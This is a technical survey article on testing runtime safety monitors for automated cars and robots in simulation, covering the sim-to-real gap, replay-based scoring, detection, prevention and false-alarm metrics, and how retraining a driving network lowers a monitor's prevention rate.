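# Validating runtime safety monitors in simulation despite the gap between simulation and reality

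## What runtime monitors do and why they are tested in simulation

A runtime monitor observes a robot, vehicle or AI agent during operation and raises an alarm or triggers a fallback when it classifies the situation as unsafe. Safety engineers have also called such components safety kernels, safety bags and emergency layers. Machine learning has made them more important because developers normally split one large dataset for training and testing, so a good test result holds only for inputs of the same kind. A robot in use meets weather, places and objects that were not in the dataset, and it has no correct answers to check its outputs against. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, argue that the safety of the whole robot remains in question unless something checks its learned components during operation.

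Showing that a monitor works requires hazards, which are situations that would end in an accident or another defined failure if nobody intervened. Most hazards in published tests come from simulators.

### A car and its braking monitor

In a simple example, a neural network drives a car by turning images from a front camera directly into steering, throttle and braking commands. This network is the monitored system. A second program, the braking monitor, runs beside it and can only apply the brakes. Production cars have a more elaborate version of this arrangement. NVIDIA, for example, describes its driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA as an end-to-end AI system with a parallel, conventionally programmed safety system.

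The simplest braking monitor does not use the camera. It computes the time to collision from the car's speed and the distance to whatever is ahead, measured by a laser sensor. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines the time to collision for two road users moving in line at constant speed as the distance between them divided by their relative speed. If a lorry stands 30 metres ahead and the car approaches at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), the time to collision is two seconds. A monitor that brakes when this time falls below 2.5 seconds would therefore brake. At a deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared, the car would stop within 15 metres, leaving 15 metres to the lorry, ignoring any delay in the brakes.

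*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) explains why such a simple rule is rarely enough on a real road. A laser reading does not distinguish a pedestrian, for whom the car should stop, from a moving vehicle, for which it may only need to slow a little. A monitor that stops the car for everything makes it nearly unusable. Camera images contain the information needed to tell the two apart, but nobody can write "do not hit a pedestrian" as a rule on raw pixel values. Many monitors therefore examine the learned component's input images, internal activations or outputs.

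In *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024) built such a monitor for a model car. Two learned detectors, one using a camera and the other using lidar (a laser scanner that measures depth), each produce a list of objects with their class, size and distance. The monitor computes a safety zone from the car's speed and steering angle, discards every object outside it, and compares the remaining objects in the two lists. If the lists differ by more than a set tolerance, the monitor marks the perception as invalid and another component starts the fallback.

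Even if a monitor detects a hazard in time, an accident can still happen, because choosing a safe fallback is difficult. The car can switch to a simpler controller, call on a human driver or brake. Ferreira and colleagues see problems with all three: few simple controllers can manage without a learned camera system, a driver may react too slowly, and an emergency stop can be dangerous on a motorway. EU law uses the term "minimal risk manoeuvre" for bringing the vehicle to a stop in a safe condition.

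### The main families

Monitors differ mostly in what they compute. A rule check, such as the time-to-collision monitor, compares a physical quantity with a limit that an engineer has set. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) describe a rule check for a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The check accepts an image only if the aircraft is inside a defined approach cone. Among other limits, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles out and have no more than 10 degrees of roll.

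A detector of unfamiliar inputs compares each new input with the training data. For the runway images, Dario and colleagues measured brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges across the training set, and their detector flags any image that is extreme on any of these measures. Other detectors use a second network trained to reproduce ordinary road images, and treat a poor reproduction as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) introduced SelfOracle, a monitor of this kind for camera-driven cars.

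Uncertainty measures estimate how strongly the data support the network's answer. One method runs several separately trained networks on the same image and measures how much they disagree. A known weakness of these measures is that neural networks are often confident when wrong.

Learned failure predictors are trained on examples of the monitored system succeeding and failing. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) recorded where a camera-based driving model departed from what human drivers had done, and trained a predictor of those departures to warn the driver early. Researchers have applied the same ideas to other robots. *ReAP* (2026) compares its own failure predictor with classifiers trained on successful and failed runs, and with measures of uncertainty in the robot's choice of action.

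Most of these monitors reduce their input to one score that rises with the suspected danger, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. But the score may track how unfamiliar an input is rather than how dangerous it is. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates this with traffic signs. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the intended operating conditions, while a rare European sign is within them but hardly appears in the training images. The network may also fail on a sign because of how its training went, and a detector of unfamiliar inputs won't necessarily flag it. Conversely, networks often handle inputs unlike any in their training data well, and an alarm in those cases stops the car unnecessarily.

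### Why the hazards come from a simulator

Animals and fallen cargo on the road are rare and unpredictable, which makes large collections of real examples extremely difficult to assemble (*ClimaOoD*, 2025). Waiting to encounter them in ordinary driving is hardly practical. According to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), showing with statistical confidence that an automated car's fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving, and a software change can mean gathering the evidence again.

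The alternative, staging the hazards, is expensive and puts people at risk. *MarMot* (2023), a study of a monitor for driving networks, cites resources and ethics as difficulties with provoking faults in a real car. Its experiments instead used a small physical vehicle that follows coloured tape at up to about 0.4 metres per second.

A simulator removes the shortage of failures to test on. The SelfOracle study used one that could switch on night, rain or snow at will, and collected 765 labelled episodes in which the simulated car crashed or left the road. *RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor for a walking humanoid robot both in simulation and on the physical robot. The simulated tests ran 4,096 simulations in parallel for each task, with 15 categories of injected fault, while the physical tests comprised only 78 trials, 63 of them with something wrong.

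Simulation also lets testers see what would have happened without the monitor. Ferreira and colleagues describe tests that run the same scenario twice, once with the monitor and once without, to see which crashes the monitor averted. On a real road, once the monitor has braked, nobody can find out whether the network would have braked by itself half a second later. This comparison matters more for a monitor than for most components, because a monitor's whole value lies in the accidents it prevents. Simulation evidence already has a place in EU type-approval law, as the 2022 regulation provides for criteria to assess a manufacturer's results from "virtual toolchains".

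### From recorded data to the real road

Several test settings fall between pure simulation and a public road. Engineers name most of them after the part of the real system they place "in the loop", where its actions affect what it senses next. The table shows the typical arrangement of the car and its monitor in each setting.

| Setting | What is real | What is simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Sensor recordings from earlier drives; the driving software and the monitor | Nothing, but the car's commands have no effect on the recording |
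| Software-in-the-loop | The driving software and the monitor | Camera images, road, traffic and the motion of the car |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The software and some physical hardware, such as the on-board computer | Sensor inputs, surroundings and usually the motion of the car |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | The car, its brakes and its motion | All or part of what the sensors deliver, including traffic |
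| Mixed reality | The car, its motion and its live sensor data | Single objects inserted into the sensor data |
| Real road | Everything | Nothing |

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, built most of these settings around one small car. In the vehicle-in-the-loop test, the car drives on a physical track while motion-capture cameras record its position 100 times a second. The simulator moves a virtual copy of the car to the same position, renders the view from there, and feeds the images to the driving software, which sends its commands to the physical car. In the mixed-reality test, the software receives the live camera picture, and the simulator only adds a virtual obstacle to it. For the depth sensor, the system compares the real and virtual distances at each pixel and keeps the smaller one, so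 that a virtual box hides the real wall behind it.

The names are less precise than the table suggests. The 2026 mapping study of 235 papers classifies six components of every set-up separately, because a label such as "vehicle-in-the-loop" does not settle which parts are real. A higher rung also does not always give better evidence. If the braking monitor judges camera images, a vehicle-in-the-loop test gives it real brakes but rendered images, whereas a recording, the bottom rung, gives it real images. The recording is therefore more informative about whether the monitor's score behaves properly on real images, but it cannot show whether braking would have helped, because the recorded events stay the same whatever the monitor does.

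### The reality gap, and why monitors are a special case

The reality gap is the difference between what happens in a simulated test and what would happen in the corresponding real one. It can arise in the images, the traffic, the motion of the car or the timing of its parts. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues distinguish two errors that it can cause. The first is false confidence, which arises when the simulated test is easier than the real one. For example, a car may stop short of a lorry in simulation because its brakes act at once, but hit the lorry in reality because the brakes respond late. The second is a false alarm about a fault. For example, a badly drawn lane marking may make the network swerve in simulation, and engineers may spend weeks on a defect that no real car has. These test errors are distinct from the alarms that a monitor raises on a safe trip, although the literature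 uses the same words for both.

These errors can affect any component tested in simulation. Monitors pose a further difficulty because many of them react to departures from patterns learned in training, and the reality gap is itself such a departure. The gap can change the hazards and, separately, how the monitor responds to them.

Munn and colleagues, for example, built a monitor for a humanoid robot that learned normal movement entirely in simulation. With thresholds also set in simulation, the monitor registers the mismatch between simulated and real hardware as a deviation. This helps engineers looking for such mismatches but causes false alarms when the monitor is used for safety. The team therefore reset the thresholds using three one-minute runs of the real robot behaving normally. This suppresses constant offsets, such as those from sensor noise, motor delays or foot contact with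 the floor. A short run cannot account for intermittent offsets, such as those that low sun or rain would cause in a camera, and the team acknowledges that more conservative thresholds can delay detections or cause the monitor to miss them.

A detector trained on real road images may classify every rendered frame as unfamiliar. It will then raise an alarm on every simulated hazard and look perfect to a tester who counts only hazards. Safe simulated trips would expose the mistake, because the detector would raise alarms there too. The tester can increase the threshold until these false alarms stop, but that fits the threshold to the simulator's images.

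Artificial hazards cause a problem that is harder to notice. If a simulator draws fog as an even grey veil, the detector may raise alarms for the veil and none on clear simulated days. It would then have a high detection rate and a low false alarm rate, but neither rate would show that real fog looks different. Rule checks are less affected because a time-to-collision rule does not depend on how a lorry looks, but testing them still requires a simulated distance sensor that makes the same errors as the real one.

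In *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams*, Wagh, Fang and colleagues (2026) set a monitor to catch 95% of stalls in simulated robot tasks, then moved it unchanged to a real robot arm. Its performance carried over only weakly, which they attributed to the external camera's limited view of the task. Other monitors have kept far more of their performance. A 95% catch rate in simulation is therefore not enough to predict how many hazards a monitor will catch in the field.

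## Scoring a monitor in simulated tests

Testers calculate a monitor's catch rate by comparing what happened on simulated trips with how the monitor responded. The trips must contain hazards, which testers can produce in two ways. They can inject a fault, for example by adding smoke to the camera image just before a pedestrian steps into the road, or they can let an imperfect driving network run in traffic until it crashes by itself. Injection is quicker, but the tester decides which hazards the monitor is tested on. With spontaneous crashes, the mix of hazards depends on the driving network's weaknesses.

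### Replaying a recorded crash

*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) takes the second approach in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In each test, the network first drives the car without the monitor until it crashes or reaches its destination, while the simulator records the starting conditions and every command.

Rerunning the trip with the monitor switched on to see whether the car still hits the van can mislead the tester. If the monitor brakes unnecessarily after 40 seconds, the car arrives a little later, when the van has already gone. The tester then credits the monitor with preventing an accident, although it only raised a false alarm.

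Terrosi and colleagues therefore replay the recorded commands exactly, so that the car approaches the same van at the same moment. The monitor runs throughout and the test program logs every alarm, but the monitor can't apply the brakes until two seconds before the recorded collision. Any alarm before that point counts as false. A later alarm makes the car brake, and if the collision then doesn't happen, the test counts as a successful intervention. The team chose two seconds based on the car's top speed of 50 km/h, the reaction time and the braking distance. The figure is plausible, because at the deceleration assumed earlier for the braking monitor, a car at that speed stops within about 13 metres. Without braking, it would cover that distance in just under a second, which leaves roughly another second for detecting the obstacle.

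In replay, a false alarm does not change how the car moves, so the test cannot show accidents that the monitor itself causes, such as a rear-end collision after needless hard braking. Terrosi and colleagues deliberately left such accidents out, so in their set-up the monitor can only help.

Replay also depends on the simulator reproducing a run faithfully, so testers need to check that it does. *CALVIN-MAX* (2026), a study of how robot policies cope with changes in the middle of a task, includes 293 control replays in which nothing changed. Of these, 283 matched the original bit for bit and 290 had the same outcome. In a test of a monitor, the three replays with different outcomes would have looked like accidents the monitor had caused or prevented. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) restored saved states of simulated robot arms 3,000 times and reproduced the recorded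 movements every time. But a stricter check showed a mismatch in what the robot policy observed on tasks with sensor noise, and the team had to repeat the affected runs.

Developers use a related method on real drives. When a human operator takes over from an automated car, a simulation can continue the recorded situation for a few seconds as if the operator had done nothing. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes this practice and its main advantage, which is that the behaviour of the car and everyone around it is real up to the takeover. After the takeover, the simulation has to assume how people would have behaved, and that assumption can largely determine the result. In 2017 Bärgman, Boda and Dozza applied such "what if" simulations to 34 recorded rear-end crashes. The share of crashes that a collision warning avoided differed greatly between conceptually different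 models of driver behaviour, whereas the benefit of automatic braking hardly changed. The prevention rate of a monitor that only warns a human therefore depends partly on how the simulation models that human.

### Detection, prevention and false alarms

The detection rate is the share of hazards on which the monitor raises an alarm. The prevention rate is the share of would-be accidents that the monitor and its fallback avert. If the monitor raises an alarm in 180 of 200 replayed crashes and the brakes avert 150, the detection rate is 90% and the prevention rate is 75%. In the other 30 crashes with an alarm, the car still hit the obstacle. Reporting only the detection rate leaves out the effects of brakes, road and speed.

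False alarm rates are harder to compare because papers measure them in different units. *Progress Probes P²* (2026), on monitors for robot policies, defines the detection time as the first moment the monitor's score exceeds the threshold, and the false alarm rate as the probability that this moment comes before the end of a run that would have succeeded. A single frame above the threshold therefore makes the whole run count as a false alarm.

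Terrosi and colleagues counted frames instead. Their monitor raised false alarms on 0.4% to 1% of safe frames. The simulation ran at ten frames per second, so a rate of 0.5% means an average of three false-alarm frames per minute of safe driving. If these fell independently of one another, 95% of one-minute trips would contain at least one. If they came in bursts of 30 frames, only about one trip in ten would. A passenger would tolerate the second pattern for much longer, although the per-frame rate is the same in both cases.

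Warning time is the interval between the first alarm and the accident. It has to exceed the time the fallback needs, but a longer warning is not always better, because an alarm long before anything goes wrong may be a false alarm that happened to fall in a failing run. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) compares two monitors for robot arms. The faster one raised 29% to 38% of its alarms before the onset of failure as determined by the simulator, against 7% to 21% for the other. Under the strict replay rule used by Terrosi and colleagues, an alarm that correctly anticipates a crash four seconds ahead counts as a false alarm.

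Designers can trade these quantities against each other. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) combines two scores, one for unfamiliar observations and one for uncertainty in the robot's choice of action. Raising an alarm only when both scores exceeded their thresholds still caught 91% of failures, with far fewer false alarms than raising one when either score did. The either-score rule gave earlier alarms and caught more failures, and the paper recommends it where a failure could endanger people.

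To compare monitors without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC, which is the probability that a failed run receives a higher score than a successful one. Chance level is 0.5. In simulation, this figure can be almost useless because run length affects the scores. A simulated robot that fails to pick up a block usually keeps trying until the step limit, so failed runs last longer than successful ones, and a score with more time to rise reaches a higher peak. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that merely counting elapsed steps gave a perfect AUROC of 1.0. The AUROC of one of their real monitors, which counts the steps since the arm last moved appreciably, fell from 0.979 to 0.637 when they compared only the early part of each run. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) guards against the same effect by taking peaks only up to the length of the task's shortest recorded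 episode.

### Safety gained and driving lost

None of these rates says whether the car is better off with the monitor. Guérin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that do. They give every situation a safety score and a mission score, add up each over the rest of the run, and compare the car with and without its monitor:

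- Safety gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it
- Residual hazard = safety with perfect perception − safety with the monitor
- Availability cost = mission progress without the monitor − mission progress with it

Each metric is an average over the test situations. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the total hazard of the unmonitored car, so their ratio shows how much of that hazard the monitor removed.

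A monitor's test result depends heavily on what the safety score counts. Guérin and colleagues showed this with a CARLA scene in which a pedestrian steps out between parked cars. A neural network detects pedestrians and triggers the brakes. The monitor stops the car if image contrast falls too low or if detected objects appear implausibly from one frame to the next. They ran the scene 53 times with twelve kinds of image disturbance, including smoke, sun flare and missing pixels.

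They first scored the monitor frame by frame on whether it noticed wrong outputs from the pedestrian detector. It had a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065, which means it detected 76% of the faulty frames and raised false alarms on about 9% of the good ones. They then scored the same monitor on accidents and on availability, measured by how long the car kept moving. Without the monitor, eight runs (about 15%) contained an accident, and the monitor averted the accident in only half of them. It also reduced availability by 80%.

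Part of that loss comes from the scoring, because an alarm stopped the simulated car instantly and for the rest of the run, whereas a real car would set off again. Still, the example shows that a modest per-frame false alarm rate can eliminate most of a trip, and that a monitor can catch three-quarters of the errors but miss the ones that lead to a collision.

Losing availability to a false alarm can also be dangerous. Guérin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022), in *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, studied a drone that looks for a landing site in its camera image while a monitor checks each candidate. If the monitor rejects them all, the drone opens its parachute wherever it is, possibly above a road. Guérin, Ferreira and colleagues found that one of these monitors removed about 80% of the hazard when scored on its verdicts about individual sites, but about a third when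 scored on the site the drone finally chose.

### Whether an alarm is worth acting on

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues apply this reasoning to individual alarms. Their monitors watch vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. At regular points in a simulated run, the test program saves the complete state of the robot and its policy. It later restores each saved state many times and either lets the policy continue or runs a fixed recovery routine in which the arm pauses, may release the object, and retracts. The team produced 128,340 such branches from 1,562 runs.

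The branches show whether anything could still have helped when the alarm came. For one policy, the team searched each of 66 failed runs for a saved point from which the robot would still succeed at least half the time. They found such a point in 14 runs if the policy simply continued, and in 34 if the recovery routine was also an option. In the other 32, neither response would have succeeded that often from any saved point, however early the alarm.

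A third response is to stop, reset the scene and start again. Its value follows from a short calculation. Let p be the share of runs that fail, d the detection rate, and S the cost that the robot saves when it abandons a doomed run early. Let f be the false alarm rate per successful run and F the cost of a false alarm. The average saving per run is p × d × S, the average loss is (1 − p) × f × F, and the monitor breaks even when they are equal:

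f = [p / (1 − p)] × d × S / F

For the monitor that counts steps without progress, p was 13.7% and d was 88%. The team measured losses and savings in resets and set the duration of a typical successful run at a tenth of a reset. A correct alarm saved an average of 87 futile steps, or 0.09 resets. A false alarm wasted 1.24 resets, because it forced a reset and a new attempt on a run that would have succeeded. One false alarm thus cancelled the savings from about 14 detected failures. The break-even false alarm rate was 1%, but the actual rate was 7.25%. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would break even at a false alarm rate of only 2% to 3.3%, depending on the policy.

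The team then judged its monitors by five common measures of detection and timing, and separately by whether acting on their alarms lowered the cost. The common measures favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but acting on the alarms did not cost less than never intervening in any of 15 comparisons. These comparisons overlap, so the tallies are descriptive, but the direction is clear. Stopping every run at step 168 also cost less than using the progress monitor.

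This result depends on the weights the team assumed for each outcome. All 262 failures in the study were timeouts, which only wasted time. If every failure that ran its course also did damage equivalent to one reset, and an alarm prevented that damage, the same formula would put the break-even rate near 11% and the progress monitor would be worth having. A car that may hit a pedestrian risks far greater damage, so the method carries over to road vehicles more readily than the pessimistic result does.

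The monitored system's failure rate matters just as much, because it appears in the formula as p. One of the monitors that had raised the cost on a strong policy lowered it in three of six evaluations on deliberately weakened policies, with the largest reduction where 34% of runs failed.

### What zero misses prove

Suppose that a monitor catches every hazard in a test. Its true miss rate may still be above zero, and a short derivation gives the limit. If the monitor misses each hazard with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of no miss in n hazards is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one for which this probability is still 5%:

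(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

| Hazards tested, none missed | Miss rate not excluded at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/n. The formula also applies to false alarms, with n as the number of safe trips. Physical tests rarely get past the first row of the table, while a simulator running on enough machines can reach the last row in a few days.

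The derivation assumes independent hazards, but ten thousand simulated variations of one junction are not independent, since a monitor that misses one may miss them all for the same reason. Simulated tests are therefore weaker evidence than their size suggests. In the robot study, the task variants came from ten basic tasks. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues took this into account, the upper end of their confidence interval for the progress monitor's excess cost doubled from 0.14 to 0.28 resets. The bound also applies only to the mix of hazards in the test, which may differ from the mix on the road.

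### A shortcut to the accident rate

Large simulated tests suggest an economical way to estimate how often a monitored car will crash. An accident requires that the driving network creates a hazard and that the monitor fails to avert it. Therefore:

accident rate = hazard rate × (1 − prevention rate)

If a network creates one hazard per 1,000 km and the monitor averts 99% of them, the car should have one accident per 100,000 km. By the rule just derived, demonstrating this directly would take about 300,000 km without an accident. Measuring the hazard rate and the monitor's prevention rate separately takes perhaps 10,000 km of driving to count hazards, plus 300 simulated hazards without a miss. This approach saves more driving with every software update if the monitor stays the same, because its prevention rate seems to need measuring only once and each new version of the network needs only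 a new count of hazards.

The formula is correct as an identity if both factors describe the same car. The shortcut fails when it applies one network version's prevention rate to the next version. Terrosi and colleagues call the whole solution illusory because the prevention rate is an average over the kinds of hazard that a particular network creates.

In a made-up example, a monitor averts 90% of simple hazards, such as failing to brake for a stationary car, and 20% of difficult ones, such as swerving into a cyclist. A poor network creates 80 simple and 20 difficult hazards over some distance. The monitor averts 72 of the simple hazards and 4 of the difficult ones, so the prevention rate is 76% and 24 accidents remain. After more training, the network creates only 20 simple hazards but 30 difficult ones, perhaps because it now drives faster. The total has halved, but the monitor averts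 only 18 simple and 6 difficult hazards, so the prevention rate falls to 48% and 26 accidents remain.

In the example, the network removed simple hazards and created more of the hazards that the monitor handles badly. The first change lowers the prevention rate but cannot by itself cause more accidents. The monitored car becomes more dangerous only if the second change also occurs.

### Five stages of one driver

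Terrosi and colleagues tested whether this happens with a real learning system. They trained a network to drive in CARLA using reinforcement learning, which rewards good driving, and saved it at five stages. Each version drove the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random variations. The monitor stayed the same throughout and used no machine learning. It compared two successive LiDAR scans to estimate how fast the car was approaching whatever lay ahead, and braked if the distance became too short for the speed.

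The table compares the drivers from the second and fifth stages, the two safest without a monitor. The last column shows what the shortcut would have predicted for the fifth-stage driver from the prevention rate measured on the second-stage driver.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor | Prevention rate | Crashes per km with monitor | Shortcut's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 | 0.070 |
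| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 | 0.086 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 | 0.128 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 | 0.143 |

With twice the vehicles, the earlier driver caused 0.69 crashes per kilometre on its own. The monitor averted 75% of them, which left 0.69 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.17. The later driver caused only 0.51 crashes per kilometre on its own, but the monitor averted only 60% of them, which left 0.51 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.20. The monitored car therefore crashed more often with the safer driver. Averaged over the four traffic levels, the shortcut predicts 0.107 crashes per kilometre, 39% below the 0.174 measured in the test.

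The evidence is stronger for the fall in the prevention rate than for the rise in accidents. The prevention rate fell by 14 to 19 percentage points at every traffic level, which is unlikely to be chance with hundreds of trips per level. The rise in accidents is smaller, and the published tables give no confidence intervals, so the increase from 0.120 to 0.125 per kilometre in ordinary traffic may be noise. From the first stage to the fifth, training reduced accidents with the monitor in ordinary traffic from 0.228 to 0.125 per kilometre. The fall in the prevention rate is enough to explain the prediction error, because a developer who relied on the old rate would have been too optimistic even if the car had become somewhat safer.

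Terrosi and colleagues present their experiment as proof that the effect exists, so anyone making a safety argument cannot simply assume that it is rare or impossible. They do not offer the figures as typical of real cars. Their driver was immature and still crashed every two to four kilometres on its own at the end of training, which let them count many events that would be very rare in a finished product. The experiment also used only one training run. They proposed repeating the training several times to measure how often the effect occurs, but no direct replication seems to have appeared since.

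### Evidence from other monitors

The closest related experiments seem at first to show the opposite. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2021) tested monitors on image classifiers after every round of training and found that the monitors became better at recognising unfamiliar images as the classifier improved. A longer follow-up, *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022), covers three monitors and four network designs and describes the relationship as almost linear.

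The results probably differ because the hazards came from different sources. Henriksson and colleagues presented the same set of unfamiliar images at every stage, so training could not change which hazards appeared. Their monitors also used the classifier's own outputs, which become more informative as it learns. In the CARLA experiment, the driver produced its own hazards, and its training did not help the LiDAR monitor. Both results imply that a monitor's score changes when the monitored network does. A test with a fixed list of injected faults would not reveal the decline that Terrosi and colleagues observed.

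Recent work shows how such a decline could arise in robots. *OGAM* (2026) tests one monitoring rule on four vision-language-action models. The rule checks whether the model attends to the object named in its instruction. It caught 87% to 100% of failures with 3% to 5% false stops, so it transferred well between these four models. In most of the failures it missed, the robot attended to the right object but failed to grasp it. If a future policy stopped confusing objects but still failed to grasp them, the monitor would face mostly this kind of failure. Detection rates for good policies are also the least certain. The best of the four failed on only 11 of 130 reworded instructions, and even catching all 11 would be compatible with a true miss rate of 24%.

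Even within simulation, a detection or prevention rate therefore applies only to a particular monitor and the version of the system it monitored. Guérin and colleagues likewise restrict their three measures to one model and one set of operating conditions. *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (2019) requires that the network stay fixed in comparisons between monitors that read its internal signals.

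This is inconvenient for developers, who retrain driving networks often. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that every change to the network calls for a new joint test of network and monitor, which is much more work than testing each separately. Simulation makes repeating the test practical, because the same scenarios can run again overnight with the new version. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, suggest updating the monitor as well, and built one that continues to learn from the retrained network's errors. That may restore some of the lost performance, but the old score no longer applies to either the network or the monitor, since both have changed.

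## Which simulated failures also occur on real vehicles

Even if the network and the monitor stay unchanged, a score from simulation applies to the road only if the simulated hazards resemble the real ones. A simulator may produce crashes that would not happen on the road, which inflates the monitor's score when it averts them. It may also miss crashes that would happen, leaving the monitor's response to them untested. A few experiments have measured both errors by driving the same course in simulation and on a physical vehicle.

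### How a simulation error becomes a crash

A simulator can misrepresent any of the six components in the mapping study by Lambertenghi and colleagues. The table applies these components to the earlier example, in which a car approaches a stationary lorry at 15 metres per second, starts braking 30 metres away and stops 15 metres short of it.

| Component | In simulation | On the real road | Consequence |
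|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario (road and weather) | Dry road | Wet road that halves the deceleration | Stopping takes 30 m and uses up the whole margin |
| Other road users | The driver behind always brakes in time | The driver behind is distracted | The emergency stop ends in a rear-end collision |
| Sensing | The laser sensor detects the lorry at 30 m | It detects the lorry at 20 m | The margin shrinks to 5 m |
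| Localisation | The car's position is exact | The position is half a metre off | The planned path shifts by half a metre |
| Actuation | The brakes act at once | The brakes act one second late | The car travels another 15 m and the margin is gone |
| Computing hardware | A fast workstation runs the software | The on-board computer needs 0.2 seconds longer | The car travels another 3 m |

Errors that are harmless alone can add up. Detection at 20 metres and a computing delay of 0.2 seconds together leave a margin of two metres. A further brake delay of 0.15 seconds would cause a collision.

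The size of an error is therefore a poor guide to its effect on a test result. A delay of 0.2 seconds changes the outcome only if the car would otherwise have stopped with less than three metres to spare. Such cases are rare in ordinary driving, but they may make up most of the hazards used to test a monitor. A simulator accurate enough for routine driving tests may thus be too inaccurate for testing a monitor.

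Differences in computing hardware can affect a network's behaviour as well as its timing. One of the nine practitioners interviewed about testing automated vehicles for *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reported that a network may behave differently after engineers convert and optimise it for the vehicle's limited on-board computer. This change would also affect a monitor that reads the network's internal signals.

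### One small car in four settings

The small-car study by Lambertenghi and colleagues compared failures across four of the test settings introduced earlier, using two driving systems. The end-to-end driver is a camera-based network like the one in the opening example, trained on 50 laps of real driving. The modular driver groups depth-sensor readings into obstacles, plans a path around them and follows it.

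Both drivers had to stay on the road and avoid two obstacles. On the easy course, the obstacles were in plain view on straight stretches. On the hard course, one was in a bend and the other just after it. A third course, in another room, had a different floor, narrower lane markings and a background that was new to the end-to-end driver. The table gives the number of runs that ended in a collision or off the road.

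| Driver and course | Real car | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, other room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | No runs | 0 of 3 |
| End-to-end, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
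| End-to-end, other room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | No runs | 3 of 3 |

On the easy course, neither driver failed a run in any setting, so the agreement there provides no evidence about hazards. On the hard course, the modular driver never failed in simulation but failed half its runs on the real car, while the end-to-end driver failed every run in simulation and none on the real car. In simulation, a monitor for the modular driver would therefore have had nothing to detect, while one for the end-to-end driver would have faced five hazards that the real car did not have.

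A fixed correction factor cannot remove this error, because the error changed direction even for the same driver. Simulation underestimated the end-to-end driver's performance in the first room and overestimated it in the second. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that the unchanging simulated visuals did not reproduce the differences that degraded the network's performance in the real second room.

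Although the counts are small, some of the differences would be unlikely to arise by chance. If the end-to-end driver had the same failure rate in simulated and real runs on the hard course, all five failures would fall among the simulated runs in only 1 of 252 cases. The corresponding probability for the modular driver is about 4%, which is weaker evidence of a difference. The match between mixed reality and the real car is uncertain, because four failures in eight runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere between 16% and 84%.

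The car's paths are better evidence for mixed reality. On the hard course, the end-to-end driver's path differed from the real one by 3.25 metres in simulation and by 0.30 metres in mixed reality. These figures are Fréchet distances, which compare whole paths in order. The modular driver hit the same obstacle in mixed reality as in the real runs, but hit the other one in the vehicle-in-the-loop test.

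### Why sensing mattered most

To find the cause of the modular driver's failures, the team bypassed its depth sensor and gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The real and simulated cars then each completed all eight runs, and the difference between their paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres.

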